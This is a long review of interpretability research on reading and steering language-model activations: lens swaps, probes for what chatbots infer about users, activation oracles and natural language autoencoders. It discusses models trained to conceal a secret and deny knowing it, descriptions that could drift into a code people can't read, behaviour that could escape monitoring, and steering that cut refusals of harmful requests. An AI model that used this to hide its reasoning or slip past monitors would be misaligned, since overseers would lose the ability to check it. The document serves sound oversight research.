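Gurnee and colleagues tested this by comparing two swaps at different depths, one between the intermediate concepts and one between the answers. If the first swap worked only because it also inserted the answer "6", both should take effect in the same layers. In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This fits a model that first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has. But this is a median over successful trials, so the layers where the two swaps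 take effect could still overlap on individual prompts.

The arithmetic prompt (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 provides stronger evidence, because the researchers could substitute the same number at two different steps. When they replaced 42 with 63, Sonnet 4.5's top answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced 21 with 63, it became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. If the direction for 63 carried a fixed answer, it would have pushed the output toward that answer both times. The result depended on which step the number replaced, so later layers must have used it in the remaining calculation.

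### The part of a concept that the lens captures

A successful swap shows that the lens direction affects the answer, but the model may represent the same concept in other directions too. To compare these directions, Gurnee and colleagues first found directions for the intermediate concepts without the lens. For China, they averaged activations over prompts with different clues pointing to China and different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the intermediate concepts.

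They split each of these directions into its best approximation from up to 25 lens directions, which typically accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder. They then swapped each part separately on 90 two-hop prompts.

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that followed the swap |
|---|---|
| The raw lens directions | 60% |
| The part the lens captures | 61% |
| The rest | 28% |
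| The rest, with the captured part held at its original values | 6% |

The small captured part therefore has most of the effect. The rest still changed the answer in 28% of trials, but the drop to 6% indicates that it did so mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the captured part.

The 6% is hard to interpret because holding the captured part at its original values both blocks one route and gives later layers conflicting signals. The captured part still represents China, while the rest represents France. The result shows which signal has more effect when the two conflict, but the rest may still contribute when they agree, as they normally would.

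### Readable but unused, and used but unreadable

A readout can show a passage's language in every task, even if swapping that language affects only some of them. For example, Claude kept writing Spanish after the swap from "Spanish" to "French". Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern across eight passages. When Claude had to name the language or work something out from it, the swap changed its answer on essentially every trial. For the Spanish passage, Claude's answer for the word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and its answer for the currency before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc. The swap largely did not affect how Claude continued the passage or whether it spotted a sentence in another language.

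In another experiment, the model used information that the lens didn't show. Claude read passages with line breaks at a roughly constant width, then continued them and broke its own lines at about the right column. This requires some record of the line length, but no numbers appeared in the readout. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break, but this adds little evidence because there was almost nothing along those directions to swap.

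When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the lens showed number tokens at 20 positions and Claude answered "46". The same swap changed the answer to "65". When they asked for only the first letter of the number, the lens showed numbers at even more positions, although Claude never wrote one, and the swap changed its answer from "F" to "S". Results were similar across 11 passages. Claude could therefore use the line length in a form the lens did not show, and converted it into a readable form when a question required it. Someone watching only this readout while Claude continued the text would have missed information that was controlling its output.

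Gurnee and colleagues call tasks like line breaking automatic, by analogy with things people do without deliberate attention. They can't yet predict which tasks will be automatic. They also warn that training could reinforce a harmful behaviour until it runs automatically, and the lens might not show it then.

Models may also hold the right answer and still give a wrong one. Datta and colleagues tested small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models from 2024 on 10,000 letter-counting prompts, split equally among the answers 1, 2 and 3. Most models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Yet at the last token of the word, linear probes recovered the correct count with more than 80% accuracy in most layers, even for words that were not in the probes' training data. The probes could do this whether or not the model went on to answer correctly.

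The probes may be doing some of the counting. If an activation separately records which letters each part of the word contains, a linear probe can add them up even if the model did not. The probes were also less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce the answer, so some of the information seems not to reach that point.

Datta and colleagues argue that the last layers then actively suppress the correct count. They used the logit lens to measure the gap between the probabilities of the model's wrong answer and the correct one. In the smallest Qwen model, which nearly always answers "1", the final layer raised the probability of "1" by about 30 percentage points. But the gap also widens if the last layers just become more confident in "1", without acting specifically on the correct answer. Patching gives better evidence of suppression, though on a smaller scale. Copying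 in the clean output of one attention head in the final layer moved the model 10–15% further from the correct answer.

### Readable early in training

Saved copies from a model's training can show whether it encodes information before it learns to use it. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) examines how two Pythia models encode whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. A probe could read this from the activations before the models' own unembeddings expressed it. One activation from step 1,000 favoured "is" when decoded with that step's unembedding and "are" when decoded with the final one. At least in this example, the activation already contained something that the final unembedding could use but the early one failed to express.

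Xun tested control in six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and found that a push along a probe's direction rarely did more than a random push. Four of the five exceptions came in the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, and all four made the correct answer less likely. The fifth was an improvement in the largest model at step 8,000, which had disappeared by step 16,000. The study found no point at which the directions became a reliable way to control the models.

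Stronger pushes didn't help either. Meanwhile, the largest model's own answers improved from near chance (0.5) to a score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect, so it had apparently learned to use the information by some route other than the probe's direction. But the test was least sensitive in the two largest models, where sensitivity matters most. In those models, a typical random push had a bigger effect than any push along a probe's direction in the whole study, so the test could have missed a small real effect. A partial repeat on two OLMo-2 models gave weaker evidence for the same conclusion.

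### How an intervention can mislead

Some interventions change only which words the model says. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. When they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" at every token position, Claude said it had thought of rugby. Across many categories, such swaps put the new word among the top five outputs in 88% of trials. This is weak evidence about what Claude was thinking, because the J-lens finds the direction for "Rugby" by measuring what makes the model more likely to say "Rugby". The spider swap is more convincing because the output is a number rather than the name of the inserted animal.

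The problem is worse in long answers, because an ablation that stops the model from writing one word may change all the text that follows, including any decision the model makes in it. Experiments that remove test-related concepts and then look for changes in behaviour have to account for this.

Comparing tasks that require naming a concept with tasks that require avoiding it helps separate the two kinds of effect. Claude read a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and the researchers asked it to name either the country described or a different one. When they ablated "France" in late layers, Claude became less likely to say "France" in both tasks, as if they had blocked the word. When they ablated it in earlier layers, Claude could still name France when asked to, but it said "France" about five times as often when asked to avoid it. Blocking the word couldn't cause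 that increase, so Claude seems to have used the earlier representation to determine which country to avoid. The comparison used 63 items, and removing a different concept of the same kind had a significantly smaller effect.

An intervention can also damage the model. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports that erasing a single direction made the response worse in 3 of 25 cases. The risk grows with the strength of the intervention, because later layers may receive activations unlike any that occurred in training. A stronger intervention therefore isn't always a more sensitive test. Doubling the strength of the general swaps raised Claude's successes from 76 to 101 out of 192, but in Ouro-2.6B, a small model that runs its 48 layers four times, it reduced successes from 73 to 14 out of 192.

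Controls help to detect whether removing a direction damages the model in general. When Wang and Reid removed the relevant concept's direction from Qwen, 26 of 36 previously correct answers stayed correct, compared with all 36 when they removed an unrelated word's direction. When they removed the ten lens directions that best described each activation, 64% of the answers stayed correct, compared with 97% when they removed ten random directions.

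Gurnee and colleagues used a much larger ablation, removing the ten strongest lens directions at every token position over a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was likely to output next, so that the ablation wouldn't just block its answers. The heaviest version reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to near zero but hardly affected accuracy on multiple-choice questions or on judging the sentiment of a text. On maths problems, Claude lost much less accuracy when it could write out its reasoning.

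The paper concludes that the model needs these directions to reason without writing. Some abilities survived, which is evidence against general damage, but tasks that require several steps or free writing may also be easier to disrupt. Translation and summarising also got much worse, though neither obviously requires reasoning through hidden steps. The targeted swaps are better evidence because the predicted result is a particular new answer, which random damage would rarely produce.

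### What a positive and a null result support

A successful swap is evidence that, on that prompt, something in the changed layers affects the answer and later layers process the replacement much as they would if the model had inferred it. The evidence is stronger if an unrelated swap has no effect and the new answer differs from the inserted word. A successful swap doesn't show that the model has no other way to reach the answer, or that it uses the concept in other tasks. The 70% success rate also doesn't measure what share of Claude's unwritten reasoning the lens captures, because the researchers chose questions with known, one-word intermediate concepts.

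A null result has more possible explanations, including that the model restored what the researchers removed. When Wang and Reid ablated one relevant direction during Ouro's second pass through its layers, all 42 correct answers stayed correct, but only 6 did when they ablated ten directions during the same pass. Later passes could evidently rebuild one missing direction but not ten, so the first result didn't show that the model could do without the concept during that pass. Swaps in Ouro likewise worked best when the researchers kept them in place through all the remaining passes. GPT-6 Astra reportedly repeats some of its layers too, so a brief intervention could be just as misleading in that model.

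Sometimes a swap can't redirect the model's answer because the model can't do the task. The readout of Huginn, another small looped model, contained the name of a passage's language when the question made it relevant, but Huginn answered none of the eight questions about a famous author correctly.

The J-lens averages effects on the output over many texts, so it can show a concept that is idle in one text if the model would say it in others. Claude's readout contained "nine" and "seven" while Claude was copying a sentence about a painting. Wang and Reid also argue that a method built from effects on the output can't show content the model is holding but not currently using, but this seems too strong. The lens is more likely to miss content stored in a form that rarely leads to any particular word, as the line lengths seem to have been.

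A null result is much more informative if the same intervention works on a related task. The swap from "Spanish" to "French" changed which author Claude named, so it was strong enough to affect the output and its directions represented the right concept. The same swap didn't change the language of the continuation, which is good evidence that Claude didn't need that representation to keep writing in Spanish. Xun's null results lack this comparison, because the probes' directions almost never improved the answers in any model.

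## Linear probes for facts inferred about the user

A chatbot may draw conclusions about its user without stating them. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report in *user awareness in frontier models* that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can behave differently when they infer that the user is a well-known AI researcher. For example, the models can become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests.

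A lens ranks tokens, and no single token stands for a belief like "this user is over 64". A linear probe, a classifier that researchers train to detect one chosen property, doesn't depend on there being such a token. Training it requires labelled examples, though, and the probe can learn patterns from them that have little to do with what the model believes.

### From labelled conversations to a decision

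Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the best-known probes for user attributes in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They wanted to show users what the chatbot Llama-2-Chat-13B had inferred about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

Training the probes required conversations with users whose attributes were known. Few real conversations have such labels, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations while playing users with assigned attributes. For a male user, the instructions included "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender."

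They then ran each conversation through Llama-2-Chat and added an unfinished sentence in the chatbot's voice, such as "I think the gender of this user is". They recorded the activation h at the last token of that sentence, a vector of 5,120 numbers, and trained separate probes for each layer. A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

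p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·h))

Here θ is the list of weights. If an activation had only two numbers, (1.5, 0.5), and the weights for "female" were (2, −1), the total would be 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, which gives a probability of 92%. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible, with a penalty for large weights. Age has four categories, so it needs four probes, each separating one category from the rest.

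The researchers trained the probes on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the rest. At the best layer, the probes were right about age in 98% of the test conversations, gender in 94%, education in 96% and socioeconomic status in 97%.

Accuracy generally rose with depth, and Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the wording of the conversation. But some rise was inevitable, because before the first layer the vector at the final "is" is the same for every conversation, and only attention can bring in anything about the user. Accuracy would rise even if the layers only carried words to that position.

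The added sentence is also a complication because it prompts the model to name the attribute, so the probe may detect a conclusion that the model reached only because of that sentence. Similarly, line lengths in Claude became readable when a question required them.

### When the probe learns the task itself

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's score could come from the probe's own learning. They studied ELMo, a non-transformer language model from 2018, using probes that labelled each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types.

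For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it fixed. If "run" got the label for adverbs, it was an adverb in every sentence. These labels say nothing about grammar, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on a control task with meaningless labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy. These results are a good reason to prefer simple probes. Considering selectivity can also change which layer seems most informative. Linear probes were slightly less accurate on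 ELMo's second layer than on its first, but more selective, at 31.4 points.

The control-task method assumes that only the probe can learn random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this. One of its probes scored over 74% on a control task, although other tests suggested that the probe was learning little by itself. Random labels are easier to memorise when activations clearly identify each word, so the control score depends on the model as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations, which penalises a probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule. This measure doesn't require researchers to tune the probe for selectivity.

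Researchers still use control tasks, sometimes adapted to a specific concern. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

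Random labels are much less useful for whole conversations than for single words. A word like "run" appears in both the training and the test data, but a conversation appears only once, so any probe would have nothing to memorise and would score at chance on new conversations. The more serious worry is that the conversation's wording reveals the label.

### What the words alone give away

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested this on the same synthetic conversations. He trained a simple classifier on counts of words, word pairs and short runs of characters, giving less weight to those that appear in most conversations. Without using a language model, this text baseline predicted age with 98% accuracy, gender with 92%, education with 97% and socioeconomic status with 96%.

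To compare a probe with such a baseline, Garg defines a floor, which is what simple features of the input can predict, and a ceiling, which is the best possible prediction from the full input. The difference between them is the headroom. The probe's score then becomes

share of headroom = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For gender, the probe scored 0.94 and the floor is 0.92. The true ceiling is unknown, so he sets it to 1, which gives

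(0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25

The probe therefore recovered about a quarter of what the simple classifier missed. The table uses unrounded figures.

| Attribute | Chance | Text baseline | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 0.11 |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% | 0.27 |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% | −0.24 |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% | 0.14 |

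These shares are very unstable because there is little headroom. The 95% interval for the gender floor is 0.89 to 0.94, so the probe's share could be anywhere from zero to about 0.45. All four probe scores lie within the interval for the matching text baseline, and Garg relies on that comparison rather than on the shares.

Some probes do well on this measure. He also examined a published probe for whether statements are true, which was trained on comparisons between numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations. The text baseline scored 0.49 on the translations, about the same as guessing, while the probe scored 0.97. The probe's share of the headroom was 0.94, so the wording of its training data can't explain its success.

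Some of the clues in the user conversations were specific to the models that generated them. When Garg trained the text classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to 88% for age, 76% for gender and 90% for socioeconomic status. Testing the original probes on the same split would be more informative, since the classifier's lower accuracy leaves more room for the probes to outperform it.

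He concludes only that high accuracy on these conversations can't establish that Llama-2-Chat forms a picture of its users, because the conversations were written to reveal the attributes. High accuracy doesn't show that the model lacks such a picture either, because a model that had worked out each user's age would produce the same probe scores.

### Whether steering answers the objection

Chen and colleagues also had evidence from steering the model, which doesn't depend on accuracy. They trained a second set of probes on activations at the end of the user's last message, without the added sentence. As the model wrote each reply, they repeatedly added a probe's weight vector to the activations in ten middle layers.

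For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered the model towards one group and then towards a contrasting one, and asked GPT-4 to match each answer to its group. GPT-4 was right for 93% to 100% of the questions, compared with 50% by guessing. When they steered with the original probes, it was right for 80% to 93%.

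The probes that were better for steering predicted user attributes less accurately, scoring 91% to 96%, below the text baseline for every attribute. A probe can therefore find a direction that affects the model's answers even if it predicts the attribute no better than a classifier based on word counts.

Steering doesn't fully answer the objection, however. Adding a direction associated with women could make the text sound more feminine without changing any belief about the user, much as swapping in "Rugby" made Claude say "Rugby". GPT-4 would still match the answers to the right groups. Some effects are harder to explain this way. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first offered direct and connecting flights, but when steered towards low socioeconomic status it claimed that there were no direct flights. Even this result doesn't show whether an ordinary conversation would have the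 same effect as steering.

A trial with 19 people came closer to ordinary use. After six turns of conversation, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. But 17 participants were between 18 and 34, all 19 had a degree, and 11 were women. A dashboard that always showed "adult", "college and beyond" and "female" would have been right at least 82% of the time.

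The dashboard's errors were more informative. One man noticed that the model kept suggesting dresses, and the dashboard showed his gender as female. Chen and colleagues saw several cases like this, in which the probe was wrong about the user but matched how the model was treating them. We would expect this if the probe were reading what the model had inferred about the user, although the same words in the conversation could have misled both.

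### Stereotypes and what users say about themselves

Role-played users tend to reveal their identity through stereotypes, so a probe trained on their conversations can't separate what a user has said from what the model assumes. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) uses 14,000 conversations built from templates to keep the two apart. The simulated user either states an identity at the start or gives none, then makes six rounds of requests about either neutral things, such as bread, or things that research links to a particular group, such as miso soup.

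The probes were trained only on the introductions, with an extra category for "no information", so they couldn't learn from the later topics that miso soup goes with the label "Asian". If a probe gives that label anyway, the association must come from the model.

In conversations where the user didn't state an identity, the probe for Gemma 2 9B predicted "Asian" 98.8% of the time after topics stereotypically linked to Asian people, and 7.4% of the time after neutral ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and 0%. However, these conversations were very different from the probes' training data, and some probes gave odd results, such as a tendency in both models to label users as children in neutral conversations. The model might also represent Asian culture because of the topic, without representing the user as Asian.

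The models' answers provide some independent support. The models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers when users asked directly about their identity, but indirect requests brought out more evidence. For example, when a user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival from "my culture" after a conversation full of such topics, it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

Stating an identity reduced the effect but didn't always remove it. When users gave their gender and then discussed things associated with another gender, the probe assigned the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time in Llama. In Gemma, the stereotyped gender also appeared 8 to 26 percentage points more often in answers to indirect questions.

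Neplenbroek and colleagues then used the probes to steer the models back towards the stated identity. This worked well, and the models mentioned the right group more often, although steering too strongly reduced some answers to little more than the group's name. When the user hadn't stated an identity, they steered towards "no information" instead. That mostly failed, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. The probe could recognise introductions that contained no information, but steering along its direction for that category didn't remove an assumption the model had already made.

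*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) compared matched conversations with and without demographic cues in five models. The strength of an internal signal for each cue correlated with changes in the models' recommendations, at up to 0.87. Removing the signal could suppress the cue's influence, often more effectively than telling the model to ignore demographics. But whether this left other attributes unchanged varied a lot between models and attributes.

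### A model that knows the user's gender and denies it

In all these studies, researchers have to infer what the model believes. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) instead trained a belief into Gemma 2 9B models. These are model organisms, meaning the researchers deliberately gave them a known flaw so they could test detection tools on them.

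The training data contained 500 user questions, each with an answer that suited only one gender. For example, the answer to a question about iron gave the recommended daily amount for either women or men. The text never stated the user's gender, so the model had to infer it. Other examples trained the model to say that it couldn't know the user's gender. The researchers also mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat, because narrow training can leave unusually obvious traces in activations.

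A smaller model then acted as auditor, guessing the user's gender from a question, the reply and the output of one tool. Each tool read a middle layer of the audited model at words like "I" and "my" in the user's question. One tool was the logit lens, and a similar one ranked tokens by how closely their input vectors matched the activation. The others used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits an activation into many features, and gave the auditor either written descriptions of the strongest features or the tokens closest to those features.

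| What the auditor saw besides the question and reply | Ordinary questions | Direct questions about gender |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52% | 50% |
| Tokens most similar to the activation | 56% | 58% |
| Tokens closest to the strongest features | 58% | 61% |
| Logit lens tokens | 68% | 66% |
| Descriptions of the strongest features | 85% | 87% |

Guessing would score 50%. On ordinary questions, the same tools did not help the auditor when applied to the original Gemma, which had no secret, so the signal came from the training rather than the wording of the questions. The best tool depended on the secret. When the auditor asked ordinary questions of models that concealed a single word, feature descriptions helped it less than token lists did. Almost nothing worked when the auditor asked for the word directly.

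Other methods found the gender more accurately than reading activations, however. When the researchers started the model's reply with words such as "The gender I've concluded for you is:" and let it continue, the auditor was right 95% of the time. Having the model write the user's next message, in which the user states a gender, raised this to 98%. Different openings scored between 45% and 88% on a separate set of questions, so the exact wording mattered. Still, anyone who can control the text that the model continues could use these methods without seeing its activations.

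Cywiński and colleagues didn't test a linear probe, and training one on their models would be awkward because each model treats all its users as the same gender, so its conversations supply only one label. Combining activations from the "male" and "female" models would supply both labels, but the probe could then learn some other difference between the models. The auditor also knew that the secret was the user's gender. A probe has to be trained for an attribute chosen in advance, so it would miss an inference nobody had thought to check, such as a wrong guess about the user's native language.

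### What a sound test needs

A sound test of such a probe needs attributes that the wording doesn't give away, topics absent from the probe's training data, and an intervention on the model. All of a model's information about a user in a single conversation comes from the text, so the text must contain some evidence of any attribute the model correctly infers. But a simple text classifier trained on the same examples should do poorly, which would leave the probe room to do better.

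Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closest to such a test in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on a total of about 58,000 real conversations and deliberately adversarial prompts. After each conversation, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user and used its answers as labels. These labels suit the purpose better than the user's true attributes, because a probe for the model's beliefs should reproduce mistaken beliefs too.

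They also trained probes on artificial messages in which the user gives an explicit cue. On a scale from 0 to 1, these probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar messages but 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on the same kind of data. The artificial and natural data differ in their labels as well as their text, so not all of the drop is a failure to generalise, but it is large enough to cast doubt on probes tested only on artificial users.

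For the intervention, they compressed the activation h from a conversation into 128 numbers and wrote them into a second copy of the model that hadn't seen the conversation:

v = A h, then h′ = h_copy + B v

Training adjusted the matrices A and B until the copy answered the questions about the user as the original had. Changing v then changed 78% of Llama's answers to the targeted question, compared with 13% for a random change of the same size. It also changed 37% of Llama's answers about other attributes, so the effect was not very selective. Some success on these questions was to be expected, because B was trained to influence the answers to them.

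A test on refusals avoids that problem. Holmov and colleagues gave Llama harmful requests and shifted its representation of the user's intent from adversarial to benign, without changing the requests. Refusals fell from 98% to 62%. Random shifts and shifting the represented gender of the user from female to male had much weaker effects.

They conclude that the model's view of its user affects whether it refuses. But the direction they use for this view almost coincides with the directions for hostility, distrust of AI and low tolerance of its errors, so it could represent how harmful the request seems instead of who is asking. Their baseline for the readout is a probe on random vectors, which doesn't show how well a classifier could predict the model's answers from the words alone. A stricter experiment would add that text baseline and end every conversation with the same request, so that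 only the earlier turns differ between users. If the readout at the final request still varied with the user, and changing it changed the response, the harmfulness of the request couldn't explain both results.

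## Models trained to describe activations in words

A verbalizer is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in sentences. It can express a thought like "this user writes in English but is really Russian", which a lens can't do because it lists separate words, and a probe can't do because it gives one label. But a verbalizer can also write a plausible description that the activations don't support. Most research on verbalizers since 2025 has been about how to tell which parts of their descriptions come from the activations and which are made up.

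### Answering questions about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers to answer questions. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read, called the target. Its prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, one placeholder token per activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each target activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

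h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The bars denote a vector's length. If h has length 10 and v has length 50, v shrinks to length 10 before the addition. The oracle therefore receives only the direction of v, at a scale its layers can handle, and then writes an answer as usual.

Training requires questions with known answers, and Karvonen and colleagues collected about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the target is instructed to behave in some way, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about that behaviour. The second is yes-or-no questions about a text. In the third, the oracle gets activations from up to 20 neighbouring tokens and has to write the tokens just before or after them. This kind needs no labels, so any text can supply examples.

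Secrets are a good test of the oracle because none of this training involves them. Cywiński and colleagues had trained copies of Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a hidden word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. The oracle was trained on activations only from the original Gemma, yet it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads activations. When it couldn't identify the word, it often gave an answer anyway, because it wasn't trained to express doubt.

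### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

Researchers seldom know what an activation contains, which limits the questions they can train an oracle on. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no such questions, because it checks each description against the activation itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a Claude model together. One is the verbalizer, which turns an activation h into a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The other is the reconstructor, which reads only z and tries to produce h. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation:

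L = E[ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ]

AR(z) is the reconstructor's output, and E is the average over activations and over the descriptions that the verbalizer writes for them. Every activation is first scaled to length 1. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run text through the target, which stays frozen, and collect activations from one layer, often about two-thirds of the way through.
2. Have the verbalizer write several descriptions of each activation.
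3. Have the reconstructor rebuild the activation from each description and measure the error.
4. Make the verbalizer more likely to write the descriptions that gave small errors, and adjust the reconstructor to reduce its error on all of them.

The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with the negative error as its reward, because slopes can't pass backwards through a choice of words.

This loss doesn't require readable text, so the two models could learn to use a code that people can't read. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. The researchers therefore added a warm start. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise snippets of text by imagining what a language model would be "thinking about" where each snippet ends. The verbalizer first learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned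 to produce activations from the summaries. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer close to this starting point.

They report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

Here h̄ is the average activation. If guessing h̄ every time gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. Even then, the reconstructor typically failed to recover a fifth to two-fifths of the variation from the descriptions. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French barely lowered the FVE, which is good evidence that the finished models weren't relying on a code.

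Reading activations this way takes a lot of compute, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Anthropic has nevertheless used NLAs to test new models before release, partly to look for an unspoken suspicion that a scenario is a test.

### The replies in Russian

One of those tests involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered in Russian, Arabic or another language although the prompt was entirely in English. One prompt that got a Russian reply mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The NLA's descriptions also referred to Russian at tokens before "vodka", where causal masking meant the model had no access to that word.

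The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was "really" Russian, not English. To see whether this was a general pattern, the researchers counted the languages named in the descriptions for five conversations, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The descriptions persistently named the language of the eventual reply well before the model wrote anything in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. This makes it unlikely that the verbalizer was inserting languages at random.

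The researchers suspected the training data because the model had drawn such a strong conclusion from so little in the prompt. If someone had translated foreign prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, the model could predict an answer's language only by guessing the user's native language from small hints. The researchers later found training data of this kind.

The descriptions could not have established the cause by themselves, but the faulty data independently supports them. Asking an oracle whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker would have suggested the answer. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the subject without such a question, so they are stronger evidence than an oracle's "yes" would have been.

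### Right about the theme, wrong about the details

NLAs also produce details that neither the activation nor its context supports, which researchers call confabulations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often this happens by running the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and having Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim that the text could confirm or refute. Claims about the theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Most false claims were at least related to the subject.

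Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several of a text's last ten tokens were also more often true than claims that appeared in only one. Repetition is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because neighbouring activations are similar and could lead the verbalizer to make the same mistake. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends reading for themes and confirming important findings by other methods.

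In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of their claims. A separate model that read only the descriptions could still pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. In one example that shows how both results are possible, the text gave the real name behind the stage name Jonn Hart. The description correctly conveyed that a real name was being revealed, but offered "Kristopher Ellis" and two other invented names.

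Those percentages probably exaggerate the problem for anyone looking for unspoken conclusions. A claim counted as unsupported if the text neither stated nor implied it, so "the user is a native Russian speaker" would have counted against the NLA even though it correctly described what Claude had inferred. This does not explain the invented names, however.

It's unclear whether more training makes confabulation worse. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and found that the rate rose as reconstruction improved.

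### What reconstruction doesn't reward

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor could be used to identify false claims, since a false claim shouldn't help it rebuild an activation. They deleted claims one at a time and found that deleting true claims raised the reconstruction error more, on average, than deleting false ones. The results were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

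Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this weakness is built into the method. Reconstruction tests whether a description is enough to identify the activation, and a false description can be enough, much as a nickname based on a false rumour can still pick out the right person. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) treats the same problem as a reason to be careful about what reconstruction proves, and judges faithfulness claim by claim instead.

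In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested whether reconstruction scores can distinguish accurate descriptions from inaccurate ones, using a released natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Qwen2.5-7B. The NLA's reconstructor converted each description back into an activation, and the score measured how closely that activation's direction matched the original's. Across 40 conversations, the NLA's own description scored higher than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then compared each description with a copy that differed in a single claim, such as one that changed "trademark" to "copyright". The original scored higher only 60% of the time. The 95% interval was 47% to 73%, which includes 50%, so the result could be chance.

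The score responded more to wording than to truth. Changing one claim increased the reconstruction error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. Someone monitoring a model may mainly need to know which of two similar descriptions is true, such as "the user wants to test the lock" or "the user wants to break the lock".

The 60% may be too low, however, because Denamganaï assumed that the NLA's original description was true. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims from a released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, apparently the same one, were unsupported or contradicted. Many of the comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, where no method could do better than chance. The test also covered only claims that could be checked against the conversation, and none about what the model believed or intended.

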